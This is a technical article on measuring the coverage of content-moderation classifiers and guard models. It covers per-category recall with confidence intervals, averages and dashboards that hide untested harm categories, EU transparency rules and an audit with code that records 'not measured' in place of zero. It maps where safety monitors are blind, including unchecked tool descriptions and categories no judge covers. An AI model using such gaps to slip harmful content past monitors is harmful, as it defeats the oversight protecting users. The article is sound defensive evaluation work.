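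The definitions also determine what counts as a miss. HaloGuard gives a bare insult a score near zero because it screens for requests for harmful help, which an insult is not. Under the example monitor's schema, the same insult is harassment, so that score would be a miss.

The team should send test messages through the same entry point as users' messages and count the flags in the monitor's final output. Testing the classifier alone would miss errors introduced by an adapter like Llama Stack's, which could turn a correct verdict of hate into "safe". The team should also test at the threshold it uses in deployment. If it lowers the threshold only for the test and measures a recall of 95%, users still get the lower recall of the deployed threshold.

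### The right category or any category

A monitor can catch a fraudulent message under the wrong heading, so each category has two recalls. Write $H_c$ for the set of test messages that belong in category $c$. Then

$$\text{recall}_{\text{own}}(c) = \frac{\text{messages in } H_c \text{ flagged under } c}{|H_c|}$$

$$\text{recall}_{\text{any}}(c) = \frac{\text{messages in } H_c \text{ flagged under any category}}{|H_c|}$$

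The second is never lower than the first. Suppose the team tests the example monitor on 200 messages from each of three categories and gets these invented results:

| Category | Flagged under its own category | Flagged under any category |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 180 (90%) | 188 (94%) |
| Violence | 72 (36%) | 90 (45%) |
| Fraud | 0 (0%) | 4 (2%) |

If the monitor blocks whatever it flags, the last column measures how well it protects users. If it sends self-harm messages to a crisis team and fraud messages to investigators, the middle column matters more, because a message in the wrong queue may get the wrong response.

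Messages with more than one harm can inflate the last column. A blackmail note that threatens to break the recipient's legs may count as both fraud and violence, and the threat output will probably catch it. The team still won't know whether the classifier catches fraud without threats. At least some of the test messages in each category should contain no other harm.

Some classifiers also flag messages without naming any category. LionGuard 2 has a separate output for its overall verdict. Tan and colleagues found that in 10% of RabakBench's Singlish messages, this output flagged the message while every category stayed below the threshold. They kept the separate output because it improved overall performance. Flags without a category count towards overall detection but do not raise recall for any category.

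### How many harmful messages are enough

Recall from a test is an estimate, and a different sample of fraudulent messages would give a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the team repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true recall. The Wilson interval suits small tests. For $k$ messages caught out of $n$ harmful ones, with $z = 1.96$, its ends are

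$$\frac{k + \frac{z^2}{2}}{n + z^2} \pm \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}}$$

Because $z^2$ is close to 4, the midpoint is roughly the recall the team would get after adding two imaginary hits and two imaginary misses. These additions matter a great deal in a test of 20 messages and very little in a test of 200.

| Caught | Recall | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 57% to 100% |
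| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 0 of 200 | 0% | 0% to 2% |
| 0 of 0 | Undefined | None |

Five cases per label, the minimum in the LionGuard 2 test, can reveal that a classifier fails completely on a category but can't show that it works well. A classifier that misses four in ten messages in a category could still catch all five.

The Wald interval, the simplest textbook formula, does badly on results like these. For 0 of 20, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) points out implies certainty merely because the event did not occur in the sample. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) tested the formula in simulations with fewer than 50 items and high true recall. Its nominal 95% intervals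 often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less.

If an output exists but caught none of 20 messages, the upper limit on its recall is 16%, so the true recall might be 10% but is very unlikely to be 50%. The example monitor always scores fraud as zero, so its recall under that category is exactly 0% and doesn't need to be estimated. The team still needs a sample to learn how much fraud the monitor catches under other categories.

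If a category has no harmful test messages, its recall is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Reporting 0% or 100% would wrongly suggest that the classifier had failed or passed a test, when none was run. Software can introduce either number by accident, for example when a programmer sets a function to return zero instead of raising an error on division by zero.

Anglin also calculated how many harmful items a test needs. The figures below are for a 95% interval computed with a close relative of Wilson's method:

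| Expected recall | To within 10 percentage points | To within 5 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 31 | 93 |
| 90% | 40 | 145 |
| 80% | 61 | 245 |
| 70% | 78 | 320 |

These are counts of harmful items in one category, so adding harmless messages doesn't help. For the example monitor, 145 messages in each of eight categories makes 1,160. The weaker categories need more, but the team won't know which they are until it has some results, so it could start with 40 messages per category and add more where the interval is too wide for a decision.

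Near-copies count for less than independent messages. Suppose the team writes 20 scam messages and has a language model rephrase each one until there are ten versions. If the classifier misses one version, it will probably miss the other nine. For $B$ versions of each original, with a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, the effective number of messages is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \rho(B-1)}$$

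If 200 messages consist of ten versions each of 20 originals, and the correlation between versions is 0.5, the effective sample size is about 36. A recall of 90% then has an interval of roughly 76% to 96% instead of 85% to 93%. Anglin recommends a further correction when there are few originals, which widens the interval slightly more. Translations of the same message into several languages raise the same problem.

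These intervals don't account for wrong labels or for test messages that differ from what users write. For example, if the test scams were invented, recall on real scams can be far outside even a narrow interval.

### LionGuard 2's dashes

The scores by category in the LionGuard 2 paper show how a results table can hide the difference between an unsupported category and an untested one. Tan and colleagues compared their classifier with five others and put a dash wherever a category was "unsupported or zero-positive". The second term most naturally means that the test set had no harmful items of that kind. The mappings at the end of the paper make it possible to work out what some of the dashes stand for:

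| System and harm | Test set | What the dash appears to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Model Armor, violence | RabakBench | The mapping has no output for violence |
| All six systems, insults | SimpleSafetyTests | The test set has no items mapped to insults |
| LionGuard 2, higher-level hate | RabakBench | Unclear |
| Azure AI Content Safety, violence | RabakBench | Unclear |

LionGuard 2 has an output for higher-level hate, and RabakBench must contain such messages because the other five systems all have scores in that column. Perhaps "zero-positive" here means that LionGuard 2 flagged none of them. Precision would then be undefined, but recall would be 0%, and a reader who took the dash to mean "not tested" would overlook a complete failure. The dash might also mean something harmless, such as a score that Tan and colleagues didn't compute.

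Azure's dash is stranger, because the paper does map an Azure output to violence, and Azure reached an F1 of 65.2% on violence in Chua and colleagues' own Singlish test. Someone choosing a classifier from the LionGuard 2 table alone could conclude that Azure can't detect violence.

Separate labels for "no output", "no test items" and "no flags" would have prevented these misreadings at no cost.

### OpenAI's accuracy figures

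OpenAI reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each of its 13 categories in its June 2026 information sheet for developers. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. The area is 1 if every harmful item scores higher than every harmless one. For random scores, it is about equal to the share of harmful items in the test. OpenAI's figures range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, with 0.790 for hate, 0.747 for illicit acts and 0.673 for self-harm instructions.

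The area under the curve summarises all thresholds, so it doesn't give the recall at any one of them. Suppose two harmful messages score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.1 and 0.05. Both harmful messages score above both harmless ones, so the area is 1, but a threshold of 0.5 catches only one of the two harmful ones. If the classifier's maker then divided all four scores by ten, the area would still be 1, but the recall at 0.5 would fall to zero.

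Comparing categories by area is also risky, because the area depends on how common the harm is in the test set. A score of 0.637 for threatening harassment would be far above chance if 2% of the items were threatening harassment, but only a little above chance if half of them were. OpenAI doesn't give the number of items in each category. The low figures are still a good reason to test threatening harassment and self-harm instructions early.

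The sheet labels all 13 figures "text only". Six of the categories also accept images, but the 0.875 for violent text doesn't measure how well the model detects violence in photographs. The results are also older than the sheet, since OpenAI ran the tests when it released the model in September 2024.

### What other developers disclose

Many makers publish less than this. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety* (2026) describes a guard model for text and images released in March. NVIDIA lists accuracy, F1, and throughput or latency as performance metrics. It warns that the model may make errors "under a certain unsafe category" but doesn't name the category. Astroware reports HaloGuard's recall and false-alarm rate overall and by language group, but not by harm category, although the model has a separate threshold for each label.

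A breakdown by category may still leave out recall. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (October 2026) compares two guard models by F1 in 14 categories of unsafe content. The new model matches the older one in nine categories, beats it in three and falls slightly behind in two. But an F1 of 80% could mean perfect precision with a recall of 67%, which would miss a third of the unsafe content, or perfect recall with a precision of 67%.

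Google's *ShieldGemma model card* is more useful. It gives precision and recall for the three harms that ShieldGemma 2, a guard model for images, covers. It also gives the approximate size of each test and the share of harmful images, which is enough to calculate the last two columns here:

| Harm | Harmful images | Recall | 95% interval | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | About 195 | 89.7% | 85% to 93% | 8% |
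| Dangerous content | About 335 | 91.9% | 88% to 94% | 9% |
| Violence and gore | About 160 | 90.4% | 85% to 94% | 10% |

Google's results for a rival model, LlavaGuard, show why recall should be reported with a false-alarm rate. LlavaGuard caught all the violent images, but its precision of 36.8% implies that it also flagged about 81% of the others. The main weakness of Google's figures for its own model is that they are labelled "optimal F1", which suggests that Google picked the best threshold for this test, and the table doesn't give that threshold. The images were also synthetic, so recall on users' photographs could be quite different.

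Independent researchers sometimes disclose more than makers do. In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose models on 1,500 social media videos and published the number of risky videos in each of three categories. GPT-4o's overall recall was 83%, but it caught only 64% of the 276 videos that showed death, injury or military conflict. From that count, a reader can calculate a confidence interval of about 58% to 69% and rule out chance as the explanation for the lower recall.

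Kang and colleagues published recall and false-alarm rates for each category in their large benchmark. On three categories based on the rules of the International Baccalaureate, a school programme, Azure's recall was 6.7%, 0.8% and 0.0%. Its false-alarm rate was 0.0% in all three, so its results were almost the same as those of an adapter that always returned zero.

The closest published model for a full report comes from Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *SalamahBench*, a safety benchmark for Arabic language models. To check three guard models, they had two experts label 1,440 chatbot responses, 120 for each of 12 categories, with a third expert settling disagreements. They then printed the number of unsafe responses in each category and the recall with its Wilson interval. These are four of the rows:

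| Category | Unsafe responses | Qwen3Guard | Llama Guard 4 | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 42 | 90.5% (78–96%) | 4.8% (1–16%) | 16.7% (8–31%) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 60 | 91.7% (82–96%) | 23.3% (14–35%) | 5.0% (2–14%) |
| Non-violent crimes | 58 | 91.4% (81–96%) | 19.0% (11–31%) | 3.4% (1–12%) |
| Sex-related crimes | 33 | 100.0% (90–100%) | 12.1% (5–27%) | 3.0% (1–15%) |

The intervals are wide, but they separate Qwen3Guard from the other two in every row. Measuring accuracy instead of recall would have hidden much of the problem. On sex-related crimes, PolyGuard classified 71.7% of responses correctly, slightly below the 72.5% that a program would have scored by calling everything safe, and it caught only one of the 33 unsafe responses.

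Abdelnasser and colleagues don't print false-alarm rates, but their figures imply that Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged about 31% of the safe responses on sex-related crimes, compared with 1% of those on defamation. They used its strict mode, which counts "controversial" content as unsafe, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The looser mode counts it as safe. When a guard model has no numerical threshold, any report of its results has to state the mode instead.

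These results have three limitations. The recalls count any "unsafe" verdict, whether or not the model named the right category. The prompts covered six varieties of Arabic, but 98% of the responses were in Modern Standard Arabic, so the results are very limited evidence about dialects. The researchers also chose the responses so that about half had a flag from at least one of the guard models. If unflagged responses were more common in the full collection than in the sample, the sample contains too few of the unsafe responses that all three models missed, and the true recalls are lower. Weighting each response by how common its type was in the full collection would correct for this.

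### A report row for each category

The example monitor's team could report its results as follows, using the invented counts from above. The false-alarm rates come from running the monitor on 1,000 harmless messages from ordinary traffic.

| Category | Support status | Input | Language | Harmful items | Threshold | Recall (95% interval) | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | Supported (identity attack) | Text | English | 200 | 0.5 | 90% (85–93%) | 2.1% |
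| Violence | Partial (threats only) | Text | English | 200 | 0.5 | 36% (30–43%) | 0.8% |
| Fraud | No output | Text | English | 200 | 0.5, no effect | 0% by design | 0% by design |

Recall here counts only flags under the category's own name. The team can add a note giving the recall when flags under any category count, which for fraud would be 2%, with an interval of 1% to 5%. It should also say which harmless messages it used to measure false alarms. Harmless messages on sensitive topics, such as advice on how to recognise a scam, usually cause more false alarms than ordinary traffic, so the false-alarm rates for the two aren't comparable.

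The support status comes from the mapping rather than the test, so a category marked "supported" can still have low recall. For example, ShieldGemma's harassment policy no longer looked like a sound match for insults after RabakBench's results. If the hate row had read "supported" with a recall of 3%, the team would know to look for a bad mapping, a broken adapter or an unsuitable threshold. A row with "no output" and a recall of 0% needs no such investigation, because the missing output explains the result.

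Each combination of category, input type and language needs its own row. If the assistant also serves Spanish speakers and nobody has collected hateful messages in Spanish, the row for those messages should have a 0 under harmful items and "not measured" under recall. The team can fill in the row's support status before testing any messages by checking whether the classifier's documentation lists Spanish.

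## How totals and dashboards conceal untested categories

A report with a separate row for each category, input type and language is soon too long for most readers, so somebody condenses it into a total. The total can look good even when the monitor has no detection for half of its categories.

### One figure for eight categories

Suppose the example monitor's team tests it on a new set of 1,000 harmful messages. The set contains more outright threats than the earlier one, so recall on violence is 60% instead of 36%.

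| Category | Harmful messages | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| Harassment | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| Sexual content | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Violence | 150 | 90 | 60% |
| Self-harm | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Fraud | 15 | 0 | 0% |
| Weapons | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Unqualified medical advice | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 1,000 | 810 | 81% |

The 81% is a micro average. The macro average, with equal weight for each category, is only half as high:

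$$\text{macro recall} = \frac{3 \times 90\% + 60\% + 4 \times 0\%}{8} \approx 41\%$$

Both figures are correct, and the 40-point difference between them should prompt someone to check the individual categories. But the team might leave out the four unsupported categories because nobody built the classifier to detect them. Micro recall then rises to 810 out of 950, or 85%, and macro recall doubles to 83%. The monitor still catches the same messages, but the two averages are now too close to prompt anyone to check the categories.

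A team with a target for micro recall also has little reason to close the gap, because it would gain more by tuning the categories that already work. The four unsupported categories contain only 50 of the 1,000 messages, so perfect detectors for all four would add 5 percentage points. Raising recall on hate and harassment from 90% to 99% would add 5.4.

Micro recall also depends on which harms happen to be common. If $w_c$ is the share of harmful messages that belong to category $c$, and $r_c$ is the recall for that category, then

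$$\text{micro recall} = \sum_c w_c\, r_c$$

The table shows what happens to the same monitor when the mix changes.

| Mix of harmful messages | Micro recall |
|---|---|
| The original 1,000 | 81% |
| The original 1,000 plus 500 requests for help with fraud | 54% |
| 125 messages from each category | 41% |
| 5% hate, 5% harassment, 20% sexual content, 10% violence, 60% unsupported categories | 33% |

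The first mix resembles a comment section, where people mostly insult each other. Users of a chat assistant are more likely to ask for help, so the last row may be closer to the example monitor's traffic. Recall within each category is the same in every row, so macro recall stays at 41%.

### Why live counts cannot reveal the gap

Many teams have no labelled test and watch the number of flags instead. For any one category, the share of messages that the monitor flags is

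$$q = \pi r + (1-\pi) f$$

where $\pi$ is the prevalence (the share of all messages that contain this harm), $r$ is recall and $f$ is the false-alarm rate. The first term counts correct flags and the second counts false alarms.

If the team knows $r$ and $f$, it can work backwards from the flags to the prevalence. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this method in 1978 for disease screening, and it is now called the Rogan-Gladen correction:

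$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

For hate, the example monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. If it flags 3,000 of a day's 100,000 messages, the estimated prevalence is

$$\frac{0.030 - 0.021}{0.900 - 0.021} \approx 1.0\%$$

So about 1,000 of the messages were hateful, and roughly two-thirds of the flags were false alarms.

For fraud, $r$ and $f$ are both zero. The correction becomes zero divided by zero, and the expected number of flags is the same at every prevalence:

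| True prevalence | Hate flags per 100,000 messages | Fraud flags per 100,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,100 | 0 |
| 1% | 2,979 | 0 |
| 10% | 10,890 | 0 |

Even a year without fraud flags is therefore no evidence about fraud. A classifier that barely detects a harm has almost the same problem. If its recall is 2% and its false-alarm rate is 1%, a change of 0.1 percentage points in the flag rate would move the estimated prevalence by 10 percentage points.

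Trends can mislead too. If abusive users switch from threats to scams, the monitor's flag total falls, which looks like an improvement.

User reports can reveal violations that a monitor did not flag. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, works out what a platform can prove from its own records. If a platform leaves a post up and later removes it after a user's report, the monitor missed that post, so confirmed reports set a minimum for the number of misses. This minimum is too low because the people who report posts are not a representative sample, but it is still valid provided that the reviewers applied the same policy to the same evidence.

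Recall can be no higher than correct flags divided by the sum of correct flags and confirmed misses. With 900 correct flags and 300 confirmed misses, recall is at most 75%. In a category with no flags, one confirmed miss shows that recall was zero.

Appeals don't expose a category that is never flagged, because users appeal removals and that category has none. If fraud is never flagged, a chart of overturned decisions will show no errors for it. User reports are also less useful for a chat assistant than for a social platform, since a user who asked for a phishing email has no reason to report it and the victim never sees the conversation.

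Agarwal and colleagues ask platforms to decide in advance how much data their check would need to find a problem. If the check could never have found one, they want the platform to report the result as "uninformative rather than clean".

### aiXamine's safety score

In some evaluations, a classifier's misses improve the published score. One example comes from aiXamine, a Qatar Computing Research Institute platform that tests language models for safety and security. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025) describe a test that sends a model 522 prompts from OpenAI's public test set, which covers eight categories, and uses OpenAI's moderation service to classify the answers. The model's score is the share of answers that the service labels safe, so harmful answers it misses raise the score.

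Suppose 20 of every 100 answers are harmful and the classifier catches half of them, with no false alarms. The model scores 90%, although only 80% of its answers were safe. If the classifier couldn't detect that kind of harm at all, the model would score 100%. A reader can't tell from the score whether the model refused the prompts or gave harmful answers that the classifier didn't recognise.

A higher threshold also makes the tested models look safer, because it catches fewer harmful answers. In aiXamine's online guide, an answer is unsafe if any category scores above 0.8, whereas in the 2025 paper it is unsafe if OpenAI's model flags it. Both name OpenAI's older text model, which caught only 0.4% of the harmful cybersecurity items in Kang and colleagues' benchmark, so an answer that calmly explained how to break into a computer would probably count as safe.

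Deniz, Popovic and colleagues acknowledge that judges can have blind spots, so they match each set of prompts to the categories of its judge, because a judge is most accurate on the harms it was trained to recognise. For the test with the first Llama Guard, for example, they keep only the BeaverTails prompts that fit its six categories. They also use several judges, so one may detect harms that another misses. But choosing prompts to suit the judges leaves out harms that no judge covers, and a prompt about one harm can still produce an answer that contains another.

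The averages then make any single gap hard to see. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) applies the current version to 121 models. In that version, the OpenAI test is one of nine tests averaged into the safety alignment score, which is one of nine scores averaged into the overall score. If a model's result on the OpenAI test fell from 100% to 19%, its safety alignment score would fall by 9 points and its overall score by only 1.

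The separate results are more informative. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models scored almost perfectly on several tests judged by guard models but clearly lower on those judged by OpenAI's service and Perspective. Deniz and colleagues suggest that this reflects "uneven coverage across safety taxonomies". One of these models, Qwen3.5-27B, had a safety alignment score of 85.6%, but a model that was mediocre on every test could get the same score.

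Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues warn that aggregate scores hide trade-offs, and aiXamine also calculates scores by category. They tried different weights for six kinds of user, such as a hospital or a content moderator, and GPT-4o's rank among the top 15 models ranged from first to fourteenth. Changing the weights helps users whose priorities differ from the default, but it can't reveal a harm that no test measures.

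A second general-purpose judge also scored the services, and its scores correlated with the first judge's at 0.985. This is good evidence that the rankings don't depend on one judge's quirks, but much weaker evidence about any particular harm, because two judges that both miss fraud will agree about it.

### Comparisons that lead with one F1 score

Artificial Analysis partnered with NVIDIA on *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison whose headline figure is the average F1 on three public test sets. The largest, ToxicChat, supplies 5,083 of the 7,232 prompts, and the smallest, XSTest, supplies 450. Artificial Analysis weights the three sets equally so that ToxicChat doesn't dominate the average. This is a macro average over test sets rather than harms, so a common harm still outweighs a rare one within each set.

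Artificial Analysis reduces every model's answer to safe or unsafe because the models answer in different formats. It asked two general-purpose models to name a category, but scored only their safe-or-unsafe labels. Beside the F1 score, it shows recall and the share of safe prompts that each model allows, so readers can see which kind of error a model tends to make. It also advises readers that recall on the harms in their own field "matters more than aggregate F1". That is good advice, but its page doesn't report recall for each harm. The page also has no results for chatbot answers, since the tests covered only prompts.

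The two Singapore studies also lead with a single safe-or-unsafe score. Chua and colleagues chose it for RabakBench so they could fairly compare guard models that report results by category with the many that don't. Tan and colleagues followed earlier studies in using it, and add that developers often need only one safe-or-unsafe flag.

Reporting a single overall score is reasonable, but that score can differ widely from the scores for separate harms, as it did for the guard models tested on GuardZoo. LionGuard 2 reached an F1 of 88.1% on RabakBench's Singlish messages when it only had to separate safe from unsafe. Its F1 was 40.0% on violence and 45.9% on socially unacceptable conduct. Some of the difference comes from messages that it flagged under the wrong category, and the overall score doesn't show how many.

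The headline scores are also less impressive than they look, because 76.6% of RabakBench's messages are unsafe. A program that flagged every message would have a precision of 76.6% and a recall of 100%, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.766 \times 1}{0.766 + 1} \approx 86.8\%$$

The best of Chua and colleagues' 13 classifiers had an average F1 of 82.3% across the four languages. That result means a team can't treat an F1 of 80% on this benchmark as a sign of good coverage. It doesn't make the classifier worse than a program that flags everything, which would be useless in practice and would have an F1 of only 18% in traffic where 10% of messages are harmful.

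### What happens to categories outside the schema

Both Singapore studies ignore classifier flags in categories outside their six harms, such as privacy or medical advice. Chua and colleagues did this to keep the evaluation focused, and it prevents a classifier from gaining or losing points for harms the benchmark doesn't define.

The rule still gives a slight scoring advantage to models that don't name the harm. RabakBench lists the question "How to secretly record someone?" as an example of misconduct. If Llama Guard 3 flagged it only as a privacy violation, the flag wouldn't count, because RabakBench has no counterpart to that model's privacy category. WildGuard names no category, so all its flags count.

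Tan and colleagues found no counterpart among their six harms for 16 of SORRY-Bench's 45 categories, including medical, financial and legal advice. SORRY-Bench has 210 items per category (ten requests, each in 21 versions). The paper lists 6,090 items for this test set, exactly the number in the 29 mapped categories, so Tan and colleagues evidently dropped the other 16.

LionGuard 2's F1 on SORRY-Bench was 73.7%. Every item is harmful, so that F1 corresponds to a recall of about 58%. If LionGuard 2 caught nothing in the 16 missing categories, its recall over the whole test set would be about 38%. The true figure is probably higher, because the classifier might flag some of those items as misconduct. Leaving those categories out was reasonable, since LionGuard 2's taxonomy doesn't list them. But a team with medical advice in its schema could easily take 73.7% as a score for all of SORRY-Bench.

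### How a dashboard makes missing data look like good news

The people who decide whether to keep a monitor usually see a dashboard rather than a research paper. The example monitor's dashboard might show these invented figures for one week:

| Category | Flags | Change from last week | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 21,000 | +4% | Amber |
| Violence | 6,300 | −2% | Amber |
| Self-harm | 0 | No change | Green: no incidents |
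| Fraud | 0 | No change | Green: no incidents |

The two categories that the monitor can't detect look the safest. The programmer who chose the colours probably wrote a rule such as "green below 100 flags", which makes sense for a working detector. The words "no incidents" add to the false impression, because they describe what users did. The dashboard only has data on what the monitor flagged, so "no flags" would at least be true.

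Other common designs hide the gap less obviously. A line chart shows fraud as a flat line at zero, which suggests that fraud is monitored and rare. A chart of the five most frequent harms leaves fraud out. A summary at the top might read "8 categories monitored, 4 with no incidents", which a manager could reasonably read as a good result.

The database behind the dashboard can also produce a zero for an untested category. In SQL, the language most databases use, a count of matching rows returns 0 if there are none. So even if the adapter stored no fraud scores, a query for the number of fraud flags would still return 0.

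Averages have the opposite problem, because SQL's standard average skips missing values. Replacing the four zero recalls in the worked example with blanks would make the data more accurate, but it would also make the dashboard more misleading by raising its average from 41% to 83%.

A chart can make missing data visible by leaving a gap instead of plotting zero. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) plots how many moderation decisions eight platforms sent to a public EU database each day. Facebook and Instagram sent none for two days at the end of July 2025 and caught up on 1 August. The chart leaves those days blank, whereas a line that dropped to zero would have suggested that moderation had stopped. A second chart, which shows the delay between each decision and its submission, helps explain the gap.

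### What EU transparency reports have to disclose

That database exists because of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms and similar services. The Act also requires providers to publish moderation reports at least once a year, or every six months for the largest platforms. Under Article 15, a provider that uses automated moderation must give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of its system.

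The Digital Services Act doesn't define accuracy, and *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) stresses that the Act requires only indicators of it. Accuracy in the everyday sense, meaning how often a monitor is right, would easily hide a missing category, since a monitor that never flags a rare harm is still right nearly all the time.

More detailed rules took effect in July 2025. According to Trujillo and colleagues, the new report templates require accuracy, precision and recall, both overall and by language. This is an improvement because recall accounts for misses. But a social platform that used the example monitor could report an overall recall of 81%, add a figure for each language, and never mention that its recall on fraud was zero. Many of the eight platforms did not provide the breakdown by language in their first reports under the new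 rules.

Agarwal and colleagues quote the rules as asking for these measures "for automatically removed content", but a platform can't calculate recall without also counting the harmful content that stayed up. A platform that took the phrase literally would get a figure of 100%, however much harmful content its system missed.

The public database can't fill the gap. The eight platforms sent it 630 million records in the second half of 2025, but each record describes an action that a platform took. If a platform never detects a kind of harm, it sends no records of it, so researchers who count the records have the same problem as the manager with the dashboard.

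Agarwal and colleagues also criticise the Act for not requiring platforms to declare a target in advance. In their example, a platform removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal, an error rate of 4.7%. If it had promised a rate of at most 3%, its own records would show that it broke the promise. Without a promise, there is no target to compare the 4.7% with. The same applies to missed content. If a platform had promised a recall of 80% in every category, a single confirmed report of fraud would show that a monitor with no fraud detection had failed.

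## Finding and repairing coverage gaps

Anyone who reads the example monitor's mapping can see that it has no row for fraud. In an older monitor with several classifiers and adapters written by people who have since left, there may be no one who knows what the mapping contains. A four-step audit can reconstruct it.

| Step | Faults it catches | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| List the schema | Inputs and languages that nobody considered | Harms missing from the schema itself |
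| Record what each classifier supports | Missing outputs, unsupported inputs | Poor detection, faulty adapters |
| Send known harmful messages | Faulty adapters, bad mappings | Harm worded unlike the test messages |
| Search the logs for constant scores | Default zeros, even in untested categories | Scores that vary but carry no information |

### Running the audit

The list should come from the running code, because policy documents go out of date. It needs a line for each category, input type and language. If users of the example assistant write in English and Spanish and can upload pictures, eight categories make 24 lines, because each category needs one for English text, one for Spanish text and one for pictures. Prompts and answers need separate lines if a classifier covers only one of them. The guard model in *HaloGuard 1.0*, for instance, judges only prompts.

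The team then fills in each line's support status from the classifier's documentation, where some limits are easy to overlook. OpenAI's general moderation service doesn't classify audio. When a chatbot uses software tools, the service checks what the chatbot sends to a tool and what the tool returns, but not the tool's name or description, so a harmful instruction hidden in a description would go unchecked. Documentation can also be too vague to determine a line's status. OpenAI reports that its latest moderation model is more accurate than the previous one across forty languages, but this doesn't establish that the model detects self-harm in any particular one of them. The team could reasonably mark such a line "claimed but untested."

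In the third step, the team sends about five blatant examples for each line through the live system. If the monitor misses all five requests for help with fraud, something is badly wrong. The team should mark the messages as tests so that a crisis worker doesn't try to contact an invented user. The team can't test child sexual abuse material (CSAM) this way because possessing the images is a crime in most countries, so it has to rely on the results that the classifier's maker publishes.

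The last step is a database query:

```
SELECT category, input_type, language, model_version,
       COUNT(DISTINCT score), MAX(score)
FROM scores
GROUP BY category, input_type, language, model_version;
```

A count of 1 means that the score never changed. Without the grouping, a hate score that varies for text would hide a constant zero for pictures. The maximum shows whether a score that varies ever reached the threshold. If the highest fraud score in a month is 0.08 and the threshold is 0.5, the monitor never flagged fraud that month.

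A score can vary and still have recall too low to be useful. OpenAI's text-only scores for the war-film frame were not constant, so this search would probably not flag them. It would also miss the example monitor's violence score, which rises and falls with threats. Finding that kind of gap requires labelled test messages.

### Gaps inside a category

A category can pass all four steps and still have a coverage gap. Suppose the team tests a new fraud detector on 100 phishing emails and it catches 95. The detector may still miss every request for a fake invoice, and the test wouldn't show this because it contains no such requests.

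Astroware built HaloGuard from a much finer list of harms than most guard models use. The list has 46 policies, 29 for harmful content and 17 for harmless content. These divide into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. Astroware trained the model to produce only 75 labels, and the final decision is either safe or unsafe. The subcategories are used to generate training examples and to trace failures. If the model misses a prompt about arson, the developers can look up its subcategory and generate more examples for it.

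Each harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart that uses the same vocabulary. For example, the arson examples and the questions about fire investigation share words such as "accelerant" and "pour pattern". Running a classifier on both sets is a good test. If it flags both, it has probably learned to flag the words themselves, and if it flags neither, it may not cover arson at all.

The same method exposed a problem with languages. In Astroware's early tests, HaloGuard missed far more harmful prompts in translation than in English. When the developers added translations of only the harmful prompts to the training data, the model learned to associate other scripts with harm and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. A test using only harmful Chinese messages would have shown excellent recall but missed these false positives.

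Dividing a test set into fine categories leaves few prompts in each, though. HaloGuard's test set has 10,451 prompts, which averages fewer than four per subcategory, counting both harmful and harmless ones. That can suggest where to look for a fault, but it is far too few to measure recall in each subcategory. A team could start with five or ten kinds of fraud, drawn from complaints about its own service, and add more when it finds a miss.

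### Replacing zero with "not measured"

The code repair is short. The adapter initially marks every category as "not measured", with a reason, and writes a number only when the classifier supports that category for the current message.

```
result = {}
for category in SCHEMA:
    result[category] = NotMeasured("no detector")

try:
    outputs = classifier.score(message)
except ClassifierError:
    for output, category in MAPPING:
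        result[category] = NotMeasured("call failed")
    return result

for output, category in MAPPING:
    if is_supported(output, message):   # input type, language
        result[category] = outputs[output]
    else:
        result[category] = NotMeasured("unsupported input")

return result
```

The function `is_supported` looks up the support record from the audit. For OpenAI's service, it can also read the field that lists the input types used for each score. For the film frame, the adapter would then keep six scores and mark the other seven categories as not measured.

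This is how the record changes for the user's message about suicide:

| Schema category | Old record | New record | Flagged at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.002 | 0.002 | No |
| Harassment | 0.011 | 0.011 | No |
| Sexual content | 0.001 | 0.001 | No |
| Violence | 0.070 | 0.070 (threats only) | No |
| Self-harm | 0.000 | Not measured: no detector | Unknown |
| Fraud | 0.000 | Not measured: no detector | Unknown |
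| Weapons | 0.000 | Not measured: no detector | Unknown |
| Unqualified medical advice | 0.000 | Not measured: no detector | Unknown |

The new record is accurate, but it doesn't make the user safer, because the monitor still can't detect that the message is a sign of danger. The monitor will let the message through unless someone also changes how the system handles unmeasured content.

Other parts of the system can easily turn "not measured" back into zero. An SQL count of flags returns zero for a category that was never scored, and JavaScript treats `null` as zero when comparing it with a number. Python stops with an error, which is safer, but a hurried programmer may fix the error by substituting zero. Code that makes decisions should check that a score exists before comparing it with a threshold.

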